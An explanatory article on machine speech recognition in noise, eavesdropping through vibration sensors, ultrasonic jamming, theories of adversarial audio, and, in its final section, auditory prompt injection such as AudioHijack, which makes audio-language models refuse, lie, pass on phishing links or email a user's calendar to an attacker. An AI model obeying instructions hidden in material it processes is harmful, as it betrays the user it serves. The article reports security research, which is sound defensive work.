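A device can combine several microphones. A voice reaches each of them at a slightly different moment, so software delays the earlier signals until the speech lines up, then adds them together. Suppose that four microphones record the speech with power *P*₍s₎ and that each also records noise with power *P*₍n₎, independent of the noise in the others. Adding the four signals makes the speech waveform four times as large, which multiplies its power by 16. The independent noises partly cancel, so their total power is only four times that of one. The new ratio is

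$$\frac{16P_s}{4P_n} = 4\,\frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio has quadrupled, an improvement of 10 log₁₀ 4, or about 6 dB. *N* microphones improve the ratio by 10 log₁₀ *N* dB, so each doubling adds 3 dB. Closing the 12.3 dB gap this way would take 17 microphones.

Unlike the noise from the microphones' own circuits, much of the noise in a room is not independent from one microphone to the next. If a fan's sound reaches the four microphones with the same relative delays as the speech, its power also rises by a factor of 16, so the speech is no louder relative to the fan. If the fan is off to one side, its sound arrives with different delays and stays misaligned when the speech is lined up. This reduces the fan's sound relative to the speech by an amount that depends on the fan's direction and the sound's frequency.

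Amplification alone does not improve the signal-to-noise ratio. In open space, a voice of 60 dB at 1 m falls to 40 dB at 10 m. If the noise there is 45 dB, the ratio is −5 dB. Amplifying the recording by 20 dB raises the voice to 60 dB and the noise to 65 dB, so the ratio stays the same. Amplification helps when the room is quiet and the recording was only too soft to hear, but a person can also turn up the volume.

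Software can also process a recording of the same words repeatedly. People in the tests by de Oliveira and colleagues and by Aldholmi could replay the audio too, but someone in a café hears a remark once, at its original volume, and probably while thinking about something else. The tests may therefore understate a recogniser's advantage over a bystander.

Distance from the loudspeaker can matter more than any of this. If a phone lies 50 cm from a faint loudspeaker and a person stands 4 m away, the sound is 18 dB stronger at the phone in open space. Four ideal microphones give an improvement of only 6 dB. A command can therefore be too soft for the person and loud enough for the phone, even if the recogniser copes with noise no better than the person does.

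Some software discards faint speech before it reaches the recogniser. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation services, found that four systems left out 26 to 32% of words when people whispered, while the others left out at most 3%. One of the four, Qwen, received only the audio that a speech detector passed on. When the researchers relaxed the detector's settings, the share of missing words fell from 32.2% to 5.7%, so the recogniser could transcribe most of the whispered words once it received them.

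Training on noisy speech probably makes a large difference. In the test by de Oliveira and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 and Parakeet had similar error rates on clean speech, but noise raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate by about 26 percentage points and Parakeet's by only 2. Parakeet was trained on about 120,000 hours of English. Its network also learns which pieces of text tend to follow each other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the version of Whisper that outperformed people learned from more than 500 years of speech, while wav2vec 2.0 learned from 40 days.

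Removing noise from a recording first can increase errors. De Oliveira and colleagues tried five programs that remove noise from speech. The one that worked best for people and most of the recognisers still raised people's error rate from 14.4% to 18.8% and Parakeet's from 5.0% to 10.2%, though it lowered QuartzNet's from 41.8% to 28.8%. The researchers suggest that newer recognisers have been trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech containing the distortions that noise removal introduces.

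### Recovering words and guessing them

Knowledge of language can fill in a word that noise has hidden. In a simplified form, a recogniser weighs how well the sound fits each possible word against how likely the word is in that sentence:

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{sound}) \propto P(\text{sound}\mid\text{word})\,P(\text{word})$$

Suppose someone says "open the front" and noise covers most of the next word. The remaining sound fits "drawer" better than "door", by 0.6 to 0.4, but "door" is far more likely in this sentence, by 0.95 to 0.05. Multiplying gives 0.38 for "door" and 0.03 for "drawer", so the recogniser chooses "door" with a probability of about 93%. That choice is usually right, but if the speaker said "drawer", the recogniser writes a fluent sentence with the wrong word, and nothing in the transcript shows that the sound fit "drawer" better.

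People guess from context too, and researchers can limit guessing by using sentences whose words are hard to predict. Patman and Chodroff did this, and Whisper still beat the listeners in most conditions, which suggests that it recovers more from the sound than people do in steady noise. Hoffner and colleagues' result for unpredictable sentences suggests the opposite, so the size of this advantage remains uncertain.

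People and Whisper also make different kinds of errors. According to the University of Zurich, people in Patman and Chodroff's study were more likely to write a fragment of the sentence, while Whisper tended to write complete sentences and fill gaps with wrong information. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found that Whisper was at least as accurate as people on English spoken by non-native speakers, but that its transcripts differed from theirs, especially in heavy noise. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, Whisper models left out the fewest words but inserted the most when noise was strong. One transcript repeated text so many times that its word error rate exceeded 2,000%. The researchers capped the rate for each recording at 100% before averaging, which keeps such failures from dominating the average but also makes them less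 visible.

The difference matters most when nobody knows what was said. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, tested eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with distant, overlapping voices and instruments in the background. The recording resembled the covert recordings that police use as evidence, except that Loakes had a reliable transcript to check the systems' output against.

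Whisper's best attempt got 58 of the 116 words (50%) right. In an earlier experiment with a section of the same recording, the best 11 of 40 human transcribers got 50 to 62% right. Whisper may have done better than most of the 40, if the section was about as hard as the whole recording. But its transcript also contained 22 wrong words, and a reader without the reference transcript could not tell which ones. An attempt three months earlier had produced only 21 words, all correct.

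When one of the musicians asked about "another big drum fill", Whisper transcribed the phrase correctly from an uncompressed file, but produced "What about not being comfortable with my weight?" from an MP3 of the same recording. Compression had changed the audio data only slightly, so the completely different wording suggests that the sound did not determine the transcription. Agreement between several versions would be better evidence that the words were in the recording, although systems with similar training can make the same mistake. Loakes concludes that automatic transcription is unsuitable for such recordings.

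### Speech in vibrations

Sound makes objects vibrate, and sensors other than microphones can pick up vibrations far too small for a person to feel or hear. In 2014, *Gyrophone* tried to recover speech with a phone's gyroscope, which detects rotation. In 2025, Basak and Gowda measured a phone's vibrations with radar and transcribed them with an adapted version of Whisper. Mic-E-Mouse, also from 2025, used the sensor in an optical mouse.

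A motion sensor takes far fewer measurements per second than a microphone. At 200 measurements per second, it can represent only frequencies below 100 Hz, a range that includes the pitch of some low voices but little of what distinguishes one word from another. Higher frequencies can still affect the data because, without a suitable filter, they are recorded as lower ones, as they would be in a microphone's converter. Different frequencies in the speech then overlap in the data, and software has to learn which patterns tend to go with which words.

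Recognizing faint speech is much easier when the list of possible words is short. A random guess is right 10% of the time with ten digits and 0.01% of the time with 10,000 words. An accuracy of 60% would be far above chance in both cases, but only with the longer list would it suggest that a system might follow an ordinary conversation.

Radar works from a distance by sending out radio waves and comparing the reflection with the original. When the surface of a phone moves by one micrometre, the wave's round trip changes by two micrometres. For a wavelength of 4 mm, this shifts the phase of the reflected wave by about 0.18 degrees. Measuring these shifts thousands of times a second produces a waveform related to the sound that caused the vibration. The radar needs a clear enough reflection from the phone, and a hand holding the phone can move it much farther than the vibration of speech does.

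An optical mouse repeatedly photographs the surface beneath it and calculates how far it has moved. If its sensor distinguishes 20,000 steps per inch, each step is 1.27 micrometres. Loud speech near a desk that vibrates easily can shake the surface enough to show up in these readings. To recover the speech, an attacker needs software on the computer that can collect the mouse's data at a high rate. A thick desk, or a hand moving the mouse, would make this harder.

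In all three cases, the recovered signal is incomplete, so the software depends heavily on learned patterns to turn it into words. This makes guessing a bigger problem than it is with a noisy microphone recording. A fluent transcript of a phone call could be mostly right and still contain a name or a number that nobody said.

### Keeping a conversation from being recorded

A person who suspects a hidden microphone is nearby can add noise. Ordinary loudspeakers would have to be very loud to cover a conversation, and the people talking would hear them. An ultrasonic jammer produces noise only inside the microphone, through the same nonlinearity that turns ultrasound into a spoken command.

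*Causing microphones to detect inaudible sounds and defense against inaudible attacks*, a University of Illinois patent text based on work from 2017, describes such a jammer. It sends two ultrasonic signals from separate speakers, and the microphone produces a third signal at the difference between their frequencies, which is chosen to fall in the audible range. By varying one of the ultrasonic signals, the jammer can fill this range with noise.

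The jammer also exploits automatic gain control, which reduces a microphone's amplification when the incoming signal is strong. A loud ultrasonic signal can trigger this reduction even though the room seems quiet. If the gain falls by 20 dB, speech reaches the converter at a tenth of its usual amplitude. Speech that would have spanned 1,000 of the converter's steps then spans only 100, and the jammer's noise masks it more easily.

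According to the patent text, the prototype prevented the recording of conversations within 3.5 m. Seven people and a recogniser identified fewer than 15% of 2,000 English words in the jammed recordings. White noise from ordinary speakers would have needed to reach 97 dB to work as well, which is loud enough to endanger hearing. Seven listeners also reported hearing none of 100 sounds from the transmitter, but seven is too few to rule out that some people would hear them.

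Jamming works less well at a distance because the noise it creates inside the microphone, like an ultrasonic command, weakens faster than speech does. If a hidden recorder moves from 1 m to 2 m away from both the jammer and the person talking, the speech-to-noise ratio rises by 6 dB. More power extends the range but makes the jammer easier to hear.

Hardware also limits ultrasonic jamming. Phones differ greatly in how strongly they demodulate ultrasound, and a recorder with an unusually linear microphone might capture the conversation with little added noise. A thick cover or an object in the way could block much of the ultrasound while letting more of the speech through. The person using a jammer usually cannot check whether it is affecting a hidden microphone whose type and position are unknown.

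Jammers have side effects because they cannot pick out hostile microphones. The University of Illinois warns that they could disable hearing aids without anyone noticing, or let robbers silently stop people from making emergency calls. A jammer used to protect a meeting could also leave someone with a hearing aid unable to follow the conversation.

Chiquier and colleagues designed sounds that disrupt automatic transcription. The sounds exploit a network's sensitivity to particular perturbations, so they can in principle be much quieter than noise that covers the speech. Disrupting transcription is easier than forcing a chosen command because any wrong transcript is enough.

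With live speech, however, software cannot wait for a word to end before calculating a perturbation to add to it. It has to predict what will work a moment later, or use a perturbation that works whatever the person says, as Li and colleagues did. The perturbation also has to survive the echoes in the room, and in the experiments with masked commands, making it robust enough to do so usually made it easier to hear.

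Even a perfect perturbation would prevent transcription only by software that it affects. The speech would still be in the recording, so an eavesdropper could try another recogniser, train one on recordings that contain the disrupting sound, or listen to the recording. An ultrasonic jammer that works also makes the words hard for people to recover, because it masks the speech with noise before the microphone's signal is recorded.

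## Why trained networks respond to what people ignore

The microphone itself turns an ultrasonic command into speech. Recognisers also transcribe masked perturbations, which never become speech, and garbled commands, which sound like noise, as sentences. The cause in these two cases must lie in the network and its training. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Much of the evidence comes from networks that classify images, so it applies to speech only where the two kinds of network behave alike.

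### Sound that the ear discards

The first explanation is that the spectrogram passes many sounds below the masking threshold to the network. Training does not distinguish audible from inaudible sound, so the network can learn to depend on either. An attacker can therefore put a perturbation where people will not hear it.

If this is the whole story, removing the inaudible sound before training and again before recognition should stop the attacks. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, built such a recogniser from Kaldi. Their filter estimates the hearing threshold *H* for each moment *n* and frequency *k*, then deletes any part of the sound *S* that does not exceed it by a margin Φ:

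$$T(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k)+\Phi \\ S(n,k) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the hearing threshold at some frequency is 30 dB and the recording contains a 35 dB sound there. With a margin of 0 dB, the filter keeps the sound because people should be able to hear it. A margin of 6 dB raises the cutoff to 36 dB, so the filter deletes the sound even though it is audible. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

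Eisenhofer and colleagues tested whether an ordinary recogniser uses inaudible sound. When they filtered this sound out of recordings (with a margin of 0 dB), the word error rate of an unmodified Kaldi rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur, which was trained on filtered recordings, had error rates of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech. They conclude that Kaldi had come to rely on sound that people cannot hear and that a recogniser does not need. But the filter also leaves gaps of complete silence in the spectrogram, and Kaldi's training data contained no such gaps. The unfamiliar gaps could have caused some of the extra errors even if the deleted sound contained no information about the words.

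They then attacked both recognisers, trying to make them transcribe 50 recordings of read speech as "send secret financial report". The attacker knew the filter and all the parameters, fed the audio in as a file and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. For each recording, the table includes only the least noisy success from four attempts with different settings.

| Recogniser and attack | Word error rate on ordinary speech (%) | Successful attacks (of 50) | Average signal-to-noise ratio of successes (dB) |
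|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, unmasked perturbation | 5.90 | 50 | 5.8 |
| Kaldi, masked perturbation | 5.90 | 37 | 8.7 |
| Dompteur, margin 0 dB | 6.10 | 50 | 3.4 |
| Dompteur, margin 6 dB | 6.45 | 46 | −4.7 |
| Dompteur, margin 9 dB | 6.68 | 27 | −7.1 |
| Dompteur, margin 12 dB | 7.37 | 2 | −15.6 |
| Dompteur, margin 14 dB | 7.83 | 0 | none |

The 0 dB row is the fairest test of the explanation, because at that setting the filter removes only what its model of hearing classes as inaudible. The usual masked attack, which doesn't account for the filter, never succeeded against Dompteur. When the attacker did account for it, all 50 attempts succeeded, with a perturbation about 5 dB stronger than the masked ones used against Kaldi. With music as the cover, the perturbations that beat the 0 dB filter were 3 dB weaker than the unmasked ones that beat Kaldi.

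Larger margins stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also delete audible sound, so their success is not evidence about the role of inaudible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that attackers had to add an average of 24.3 dB more noise against Dompteur than masked attacks on Kaldi needed, but that average comes from the only two attacks that worked at a margin of 12 dB.

In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100. They heard each original, a masked attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately noisy version. The version played accounted for 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people can easily tell attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings. But these percentages are weak evidence about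 the 0 dB attacks, because they also reflect ratings of the clean original and the noisy version, which anyone would rate far apart.

Inaudible sound therefore explains how a perturbation can stay hidden, but not why the network responds to it. Dompteur, a recogniser that removes sound people cannot hear, still transcribed an ordinary sentence as one about a financial report when audible noise was added. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe making people hear the hidden words in such noise as a future goal.

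### Patterns that predict the answer

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the cause lies in the training data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the right answer. Some of these patterns predict it well, but people don't use them, and they are so faint that a tiny change to the input can reverse them. If a network has learned such a pattern, an attacker can change its answer by reversing the pattern. On this view the network is working as trained, because the pattern does predict the answer on ordinary data.

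Their definitions make this exact. Take a task with two classes, and let *y* be +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature *f* is any number computed from the input *x*. It is useful if it tends to agree with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after the worst perturbation *δ* from a permitted set Δ:

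$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful but non-robust. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the class in 80% of recordings. Its average agreement is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it is worth learning. If a permitted perturbation can always flip the feature's sign, an attacker can lower that average to −1, and a network that relies on the feature will be wrong every time.

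To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a faint perturbation to each picture so that a trained network put it in another class, chosen at random, and then gave the picture that class as its new label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "ship" while still looking like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures, almost all of which a person would call mislabelled, and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. The new network classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures and 10% for guessing.

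In a harder version, the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was labelled, say, a ship. The visible content was now consistently paired with the wrong label, but the new network still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

None of these studies repeated the relabelling experiment with speech, and the evidence from speech conflicts with one of the theory's predictions. According to the theory, two networks that learn from similar data should pick up similar patterns, so an adversarial example made for one should often work on the other. This is called transfer, and it is common with images. *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes audio examples that fooled DeepSpeech but not Kaldi, and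 others that failed on a slightly modified version of the recogniser they were made for.

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) found little transfer even between speech models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. In its easiest test, the target was the text the recogniser already ranked second for the recording. Only 6.5% of the examples with little distortion transferred, compared with 40% of those with more distortion. For the third-ranked text, the figures were 3% and 31%. *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes that differences between models are the main obstacle. It suggests that earlier examples were fitted too closely to one model, and that sturdier perturbations would transfer better.

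*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a study of images, offers a way to reconcile these results. It argues that there are two kinds of adversarial examples. Some alter predictive patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed. Others, which the paper calls bugs, exploit an accidental blind spot in one particular network. To tell them apart, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. A perturbation that also changed the copies' outputs was counted as altering a shared pattern, while one that had little effect on them was counted as a bug.

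Weak perturbations were often bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered shared patterns. The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, as they had during training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time, but those built not to transfer kept theirs only 4% of the time and went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

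Many speech perturbations look more like these bugs. They rarely transfer when quiet and transfer more often when louder, and adding faint random noise made Carlini and Wagner's examples fail. This is an analogy, because Crawford and colleagues tested only images. They also accept that most examples may lie between the two sorts. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed that adversarial examples could have causes other than predictive patterns.

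It is also unclear how foreign the predictive patterns are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. In speech, the equivalent might be the short burst of noise that helps distinguish "t" from "d". An attacker could add a sound close enough to that burst for a network to detect a "t", while a listener, who also needs the rest of the sound, would not hear one.

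### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why an attacker has to change so little. A network's input consists of thousands of numbers, and each can change by an amount too small to notice. If all the changes push the network's score the same way, their effects add up.

The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each audio sample *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results:

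$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

One second of sound at 16 kHz has *n* = 16,000 samples. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker change each sample by 0.001, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1. The attacker raises the samples with positive weights and lowers those with negative ones. Every change then adds 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the score, and all of them together add

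$$16{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.16$$

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Each one raises or lowers the score by 0.00001, and the typical size of the sum of *n* random signs is √*n*, about 126 for 16,000 samples, so the score shifts by about 0.0013. The aligned changes shift it by 0.16, about 126 times as much. If the network's answer changes when the score moves by 0.1, the aligned changes are easily enough to change it, while random noise would almost never do so. To get a shift of 0.16 from a single sample, the attacker would have to change that sample by 16, far beyond the range of values the recording can store.

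The advantage grows with the length of the input. With two seconds of sound, the aligned shift doubles to 0.32, while the random shift rises only to about 0.0018. This fits Carlini and Wagner's observation that longer recordings are easier to attack. In a real recogniser, the advantage must level off because each word depends mainly on the sound around it.

Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with a method that calculates once the best direction to change each input value, then changes them all in a single step. A network that reads handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the images altered this way. Adversarial training, which includes such images in the training data, cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, as expected if random changes cancel out.

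The drop to 17.9% also shows that a large number of inputs is not enough to make a network vulnerable. The images had as many pixels as before, so the weights that training produces must matter too. The arithmetic does not explain why ordinary training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

Real networks are not linear either. Many image networks divide their possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output follows one exact linear formula. If the linear explanation held strictly, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the path towards an adversarial example crossed more boundaries between regions than a random path. The paper concludes that this refutes the assumption behind the explanation. The finding does rule out exact linearity, but a response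 made of many slightly different linear pieces can still be close to a straight line, and the number of pieces does not measure how far the response bends.

Speech recognisers seem to be less linear. According to *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach*, Carlini and Wagner found the one-step method ineffective against speech and attributed this to the recogniser's nonlinearity. Their attack takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each. Within one step, thousands of small changes still add up much as they would in a linear model, so the arithmetic still explains why small perturbations can have large effects. However, it cannot predict how large a perturbation a given recogniser will need.

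### Different sounds, same response

A recogniser must also ignore many differences. The word "door" is the same whether a child or an adult says it, quickly or slowly, so the network has to respond in nearly the same way to very different recordings. A difference that leaves the response unchanged is called an invariance. In training, the network learns which recordings contain the same word, but it gets almost no guidance on sounds that nobody would record, such as structured noise, so it may treat some of them as equivalent to speech.

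In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for different sounds that a network processes as equivalent. They gave a network a recorded word and measured the response at one of its stages. They then adjusted white noise until it produced almost the same response at that stage. The resulting sound is called a model metamer. If two sounds produce the same response at one stage, they also produce the same response at every later stage, so the network gives both the same label.

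They did this for two networks that recognise words. Twenty people listened to two-second clips and picked the word in the middle from a list of 793. Metamers from the early stages still resembled the recordings, and the listeners recognised most of the words. They recognised far fewer in metamers from the late stages, which sounded like noise, although the networks still labelled these correctly.

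Both networks began with a fixed stage modelled on the filtering in the cochlea, so the stages that learned from data received a signal closer to what the ear sends to the brain than an ordinary recording is. The mismatch still appeared in those learned stages. This agrees with the Dompteur result, where a network limited to audible sound was still vulnerable to attack.

Feather and colleagues could not directly rule out that people have similarly extreme invariances, because nobody can read out a listener's brain in enough detail to construct that listener's metamers. *MAME* describes a method that uses people's feedback to search for human metamers instead. Feather and colleagues' main argument against this possibility is that some changes to a network make its metamers much easier to recognise, which suggests that recognition does not require such extreme invariances.

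Adversarial training was one such change. It helped most when the perturbations were added to the output of the cochlear stage rather than to the raw sound, and random perturbations did not bring the same benefit. Even then, people could not recognise many of the late-stage metamers. Among the adversarially trained speech networks, resistance to attack had no obvious relationship to how recognisable the metamers were.

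The metamers that people found hard to recognise were generally also the ones that other networks mislabelled. Much of the mismatch between a network and people is therefore specific to that network rather than shared by all networks. Crawford and colleagues' bugs are also specific to one network, although a bug is a change that the network wrongly reacts to and a metamer is a change that it wrongly fails to react to.

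In an attack on the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner made it output 50 characters per second, the most its design allows and about three times the speed of ordinary conversation. No one could speak the text that fast, but DeepSpeech does not require its input to be something a person could say.

### Which explanation fits which sound

The explanations are mostly compatible, because they answer different questions about the same attack. When an attacker alters a song so that a network transcribes it as a command, the perturbation can be hidden below the song's masking threshold. Inside the network, it acts on predictive patterns and bugs, and it can stay quiet because many small effects add up. The disagreement is over how much of the attack's success is due to patterns in the data and how much to accidents of one network. Attacks on speech recognition transfer poorly between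 networks, which is evidence that accidents matter more there.

The fourth explanation applies to garbled commands, which work because the recogniser treats a harsh noise and a spoken phrase as equivalent. People can easily hear the noise, so the masking threshold is irrelevant, and the changes are large. Part of this equivalence arises before the network, in the features that leave out the timing of the waves, and metamers show that the network adds further equivalences.

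None of the four applies to demodulated ultrasound, which is already speech when it reaches the network. A person who played back the recording would probably understand it, so a recogniser that transcribes it is working correctly, and one with perfectly human hearing would do the same. Dompteur's filter would not remove the command, because it deletes only sounds that are inaudible in the recording, where the command may be the loudest sound. The same is true of laser commands. The exception is VRIFLE, which sends a perturbation by ultrasound and needs both a nonlinear microphone and a network whose output the perturbation can control.

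Faint speech needs no special explanation either, since the words really are in the sound and the recogniser only has to extract them.

### Larger models and more data

If the mismatch came from too little training or too small a network, it should shrink as recognisers grow. Resistance to ordinary noise does improve. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on 114 kinds of difficulty, including background noise, echoes, sound effects and adversarial attacks. Larger models tended to be more robust, even when the smaller ones had learned from much more data. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports a similar trend for Whisper, whose larger versions were better at detecting synthetic voices in degraded audio. However, that is a different task from transcription, and the degradation was not an attack.

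This has not brought resistance to attack. In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), adversarial examples fooled Whisper models of every size on a large majority of inputs, and Whisper resisted untargeted attacks no better than earlier recognisers had. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reviews later attacks and still describes Whisper as highly vulnerable. Shen says the smallest Whisper models are less robust than the larger ones, but tested only two small models.

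*TransferBreaker* (2026) directly measured the effect of more training data. The researchers further trained two published models, a medium-sized Whisper and a large version of wav2vec 2.0, on up to 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. At intervals, they tested each model on ordinary speech and on adversarial examples made for the original model. Accuracy on ordinary speech improved steadily, but the word error rate on the adversarial examples fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours and stayed near 82%.

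*TransferBreaker* concludes that the weakness is fundamental and not due to a lack of suitable data. Its experiment supports a narrower claim, because further training starts from the published model's parameters and the new model may inherit the weaknesses that the attacker exploited. This would also explain why these examples transferred so well when examples for separately trained recognisers usually do not. Training a recogniser from scratch on far more speech might have a different effect. The result is still discouraging for anyone who adapts a public model to their own recordings, because an attacker can prepare the examples on the public version.

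More training data did not help with metamers, at least in vision. Feather and colleagues tested five image networks trained on much more data than usual, and people still recognized the networks' late-stage metamers at rates close to chance. The study did not include the same comparison for speech.

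## Hidden instructions to language models that accept audio

A hidden sound can make a speech recogniser write the wrong words, but any harm depends on what other software does with the transcript. An audio-language model replies to the sound directly, and developers increasingly connect such models to tools that search the web, download files or send email. A hidden sound that changes the model's output can then change what those tools do.

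Suppose someone gives an assistant a recording of a meeting and types "summarise this". The user intends only the typed words as an instruction, but the model processes the text and the recording as one sequence, with no reliable boundary between instructions and material to analyse. Many of these models are also trained to follow spoken requests, so a sentence in the recording such as "email the minutes to this address" may work as a command.

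In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in audio that a user then gives to an audio-language model. The attacker controls the recording, which might be a podcast, a voice message or one participant's audio in an online meeting, but neither sees nor controls the user's request. The hidden instructions therefore have to work whatever the user asks, and the audio must not make the user suspicious. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden answers out of the model, so the sound does not need to be hidden.

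In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five leading models in four attack scenarios and found large differences in how easily injected audio misled them.

### The first demonstration

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) first showed that a sound could carry a hidden instruction to a language model, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Their audio attack targeted PandaGPT, an openly available chatbot that accepts text, images and sound.

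The researchers used an adversarial example to make the model begin its reply with text they had chosen. When the user asked PandaGPT to describe one altered sound, it returned a phishing message, which tries to lure the reader to a fraudulent website. Mixing a spoken instruction into a recording did not work. Trying to give the recording the same internal representation as a written instruction also failed, because the model represents sound and text too differently.

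Another recording affected the rest of the conversation by making PandaGPT begin by saying it would follow an instruction to mention Italy in its answers. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation again before each new reply, so that statement kept influencing its answers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that even a model with no internet access is exposed to this attack, because the user supplies the recording.

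These attacks were a few proofs of concept, and the researchers did not measure a success rate. The attacker needed access to the model's parameters, and the user could see the planted promise in the model's first reply. The researchers set no limit on the perturbation and did not try to hide it from listeners.

### AudioHijack

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into an attack called AudioHijack and tested it on 13 open models. They presented their paper, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. AudioHijack also alters a recording so that the model begins its reply with text the attacker has chosen. If that text is a request to use a tool, the software around the model may carry it out.

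Since the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, Chen and colleagues designed each recording to work with many sample requests, much as Qin and colleagues designed perturbations for many rooms. They also designed the recordings to receive more of the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of output. This leaves less weight for the user's request. On one model, recordings designed for a single request succeeded with 18 to 65% of new requests, depending on the target behaviour and on whether the design took attention into account. Recordings designed for many requests succeeded with more than 77% of new requests.

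Some of the models convert sound into discrete codes by choosing the closest match from a fixed list. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the code the same, so the attacker's software cannot measure whether the change helped. Chen and colleagues replaced this choice with a smooth approximation while designing the perturbation.

They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the audio
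- refusing an ordinary request
- giving false information
- passing on a malicious link
- adopting a different persona
- using tools without authorisation

For the five behaviours that do not involve tools, the researchers tested ten target texts on each of the 13 models with 100 requests not used in the design, for a total of 13,000 trials. Three other language models judged whether each reply showed the intended behaviour. The average success rate was between 84 and 94%, depending on the behaviour.

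Only three of the models could use tools. For these, the success rate is the product of three proportions:

$$\text{success} = P_i \times P_s \times P_e$$

In the hardest test, the model had to look up the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. Mistral's Voxtral Mini tried to use the tools in 63% of trials. Of those attempts, 97% had correct syntax, and 96% of the correctly written attempts ran with the intended details, which amounts to about 59% of all trials. The model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

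The paper's headline figure is an average success rate of 79 to 96%, depending on the task, on requests not used in the design. The lowest average, for the calendar and email task, and the highest, for a web search, both come from the tests with tools, so each covers three models rather than 13.

SpeechGPT was much harder to control. The intended behaviour appeared in only 15 to 42% of trials, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its small set of 1,000 audio codes. Two other models that use codes have more than 16,300 each, so an attacker can influence their input more finely. SpeechGPT's resistance therefore probably comes from its coarse representation of sound, not from an ability to distinguish instructions from the material it is meant to process.

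The attack is also weaker on long recordings, because the model's attention is spread over more audio. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of recordings lasting from one to ten minutes, trying to make Gemma-3n, the smallest model, claim that it could not process audio. The success rate fell from 97% for the shortest recordings to 58% for the longest. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recordings raised their success rate to 89%.

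### From open models to commercial agents

AudioHijack needs a model's architecture and weights to design a recording. An attacker can download these for an open model but not for a closed one such as GPT-4o. However, some companies sell access to models whose weights they also publish. Chen and colleagues made recordings using their own copies of such models, then sent them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The table shows how often the recordings made each agent misbehave as intended.

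| Behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal (%) | Mistral, Voxtral Mini (%) | Mistral, Voxtral Small (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses a request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| Gives false information | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts a persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses tools | 58 | 65 | 41 |

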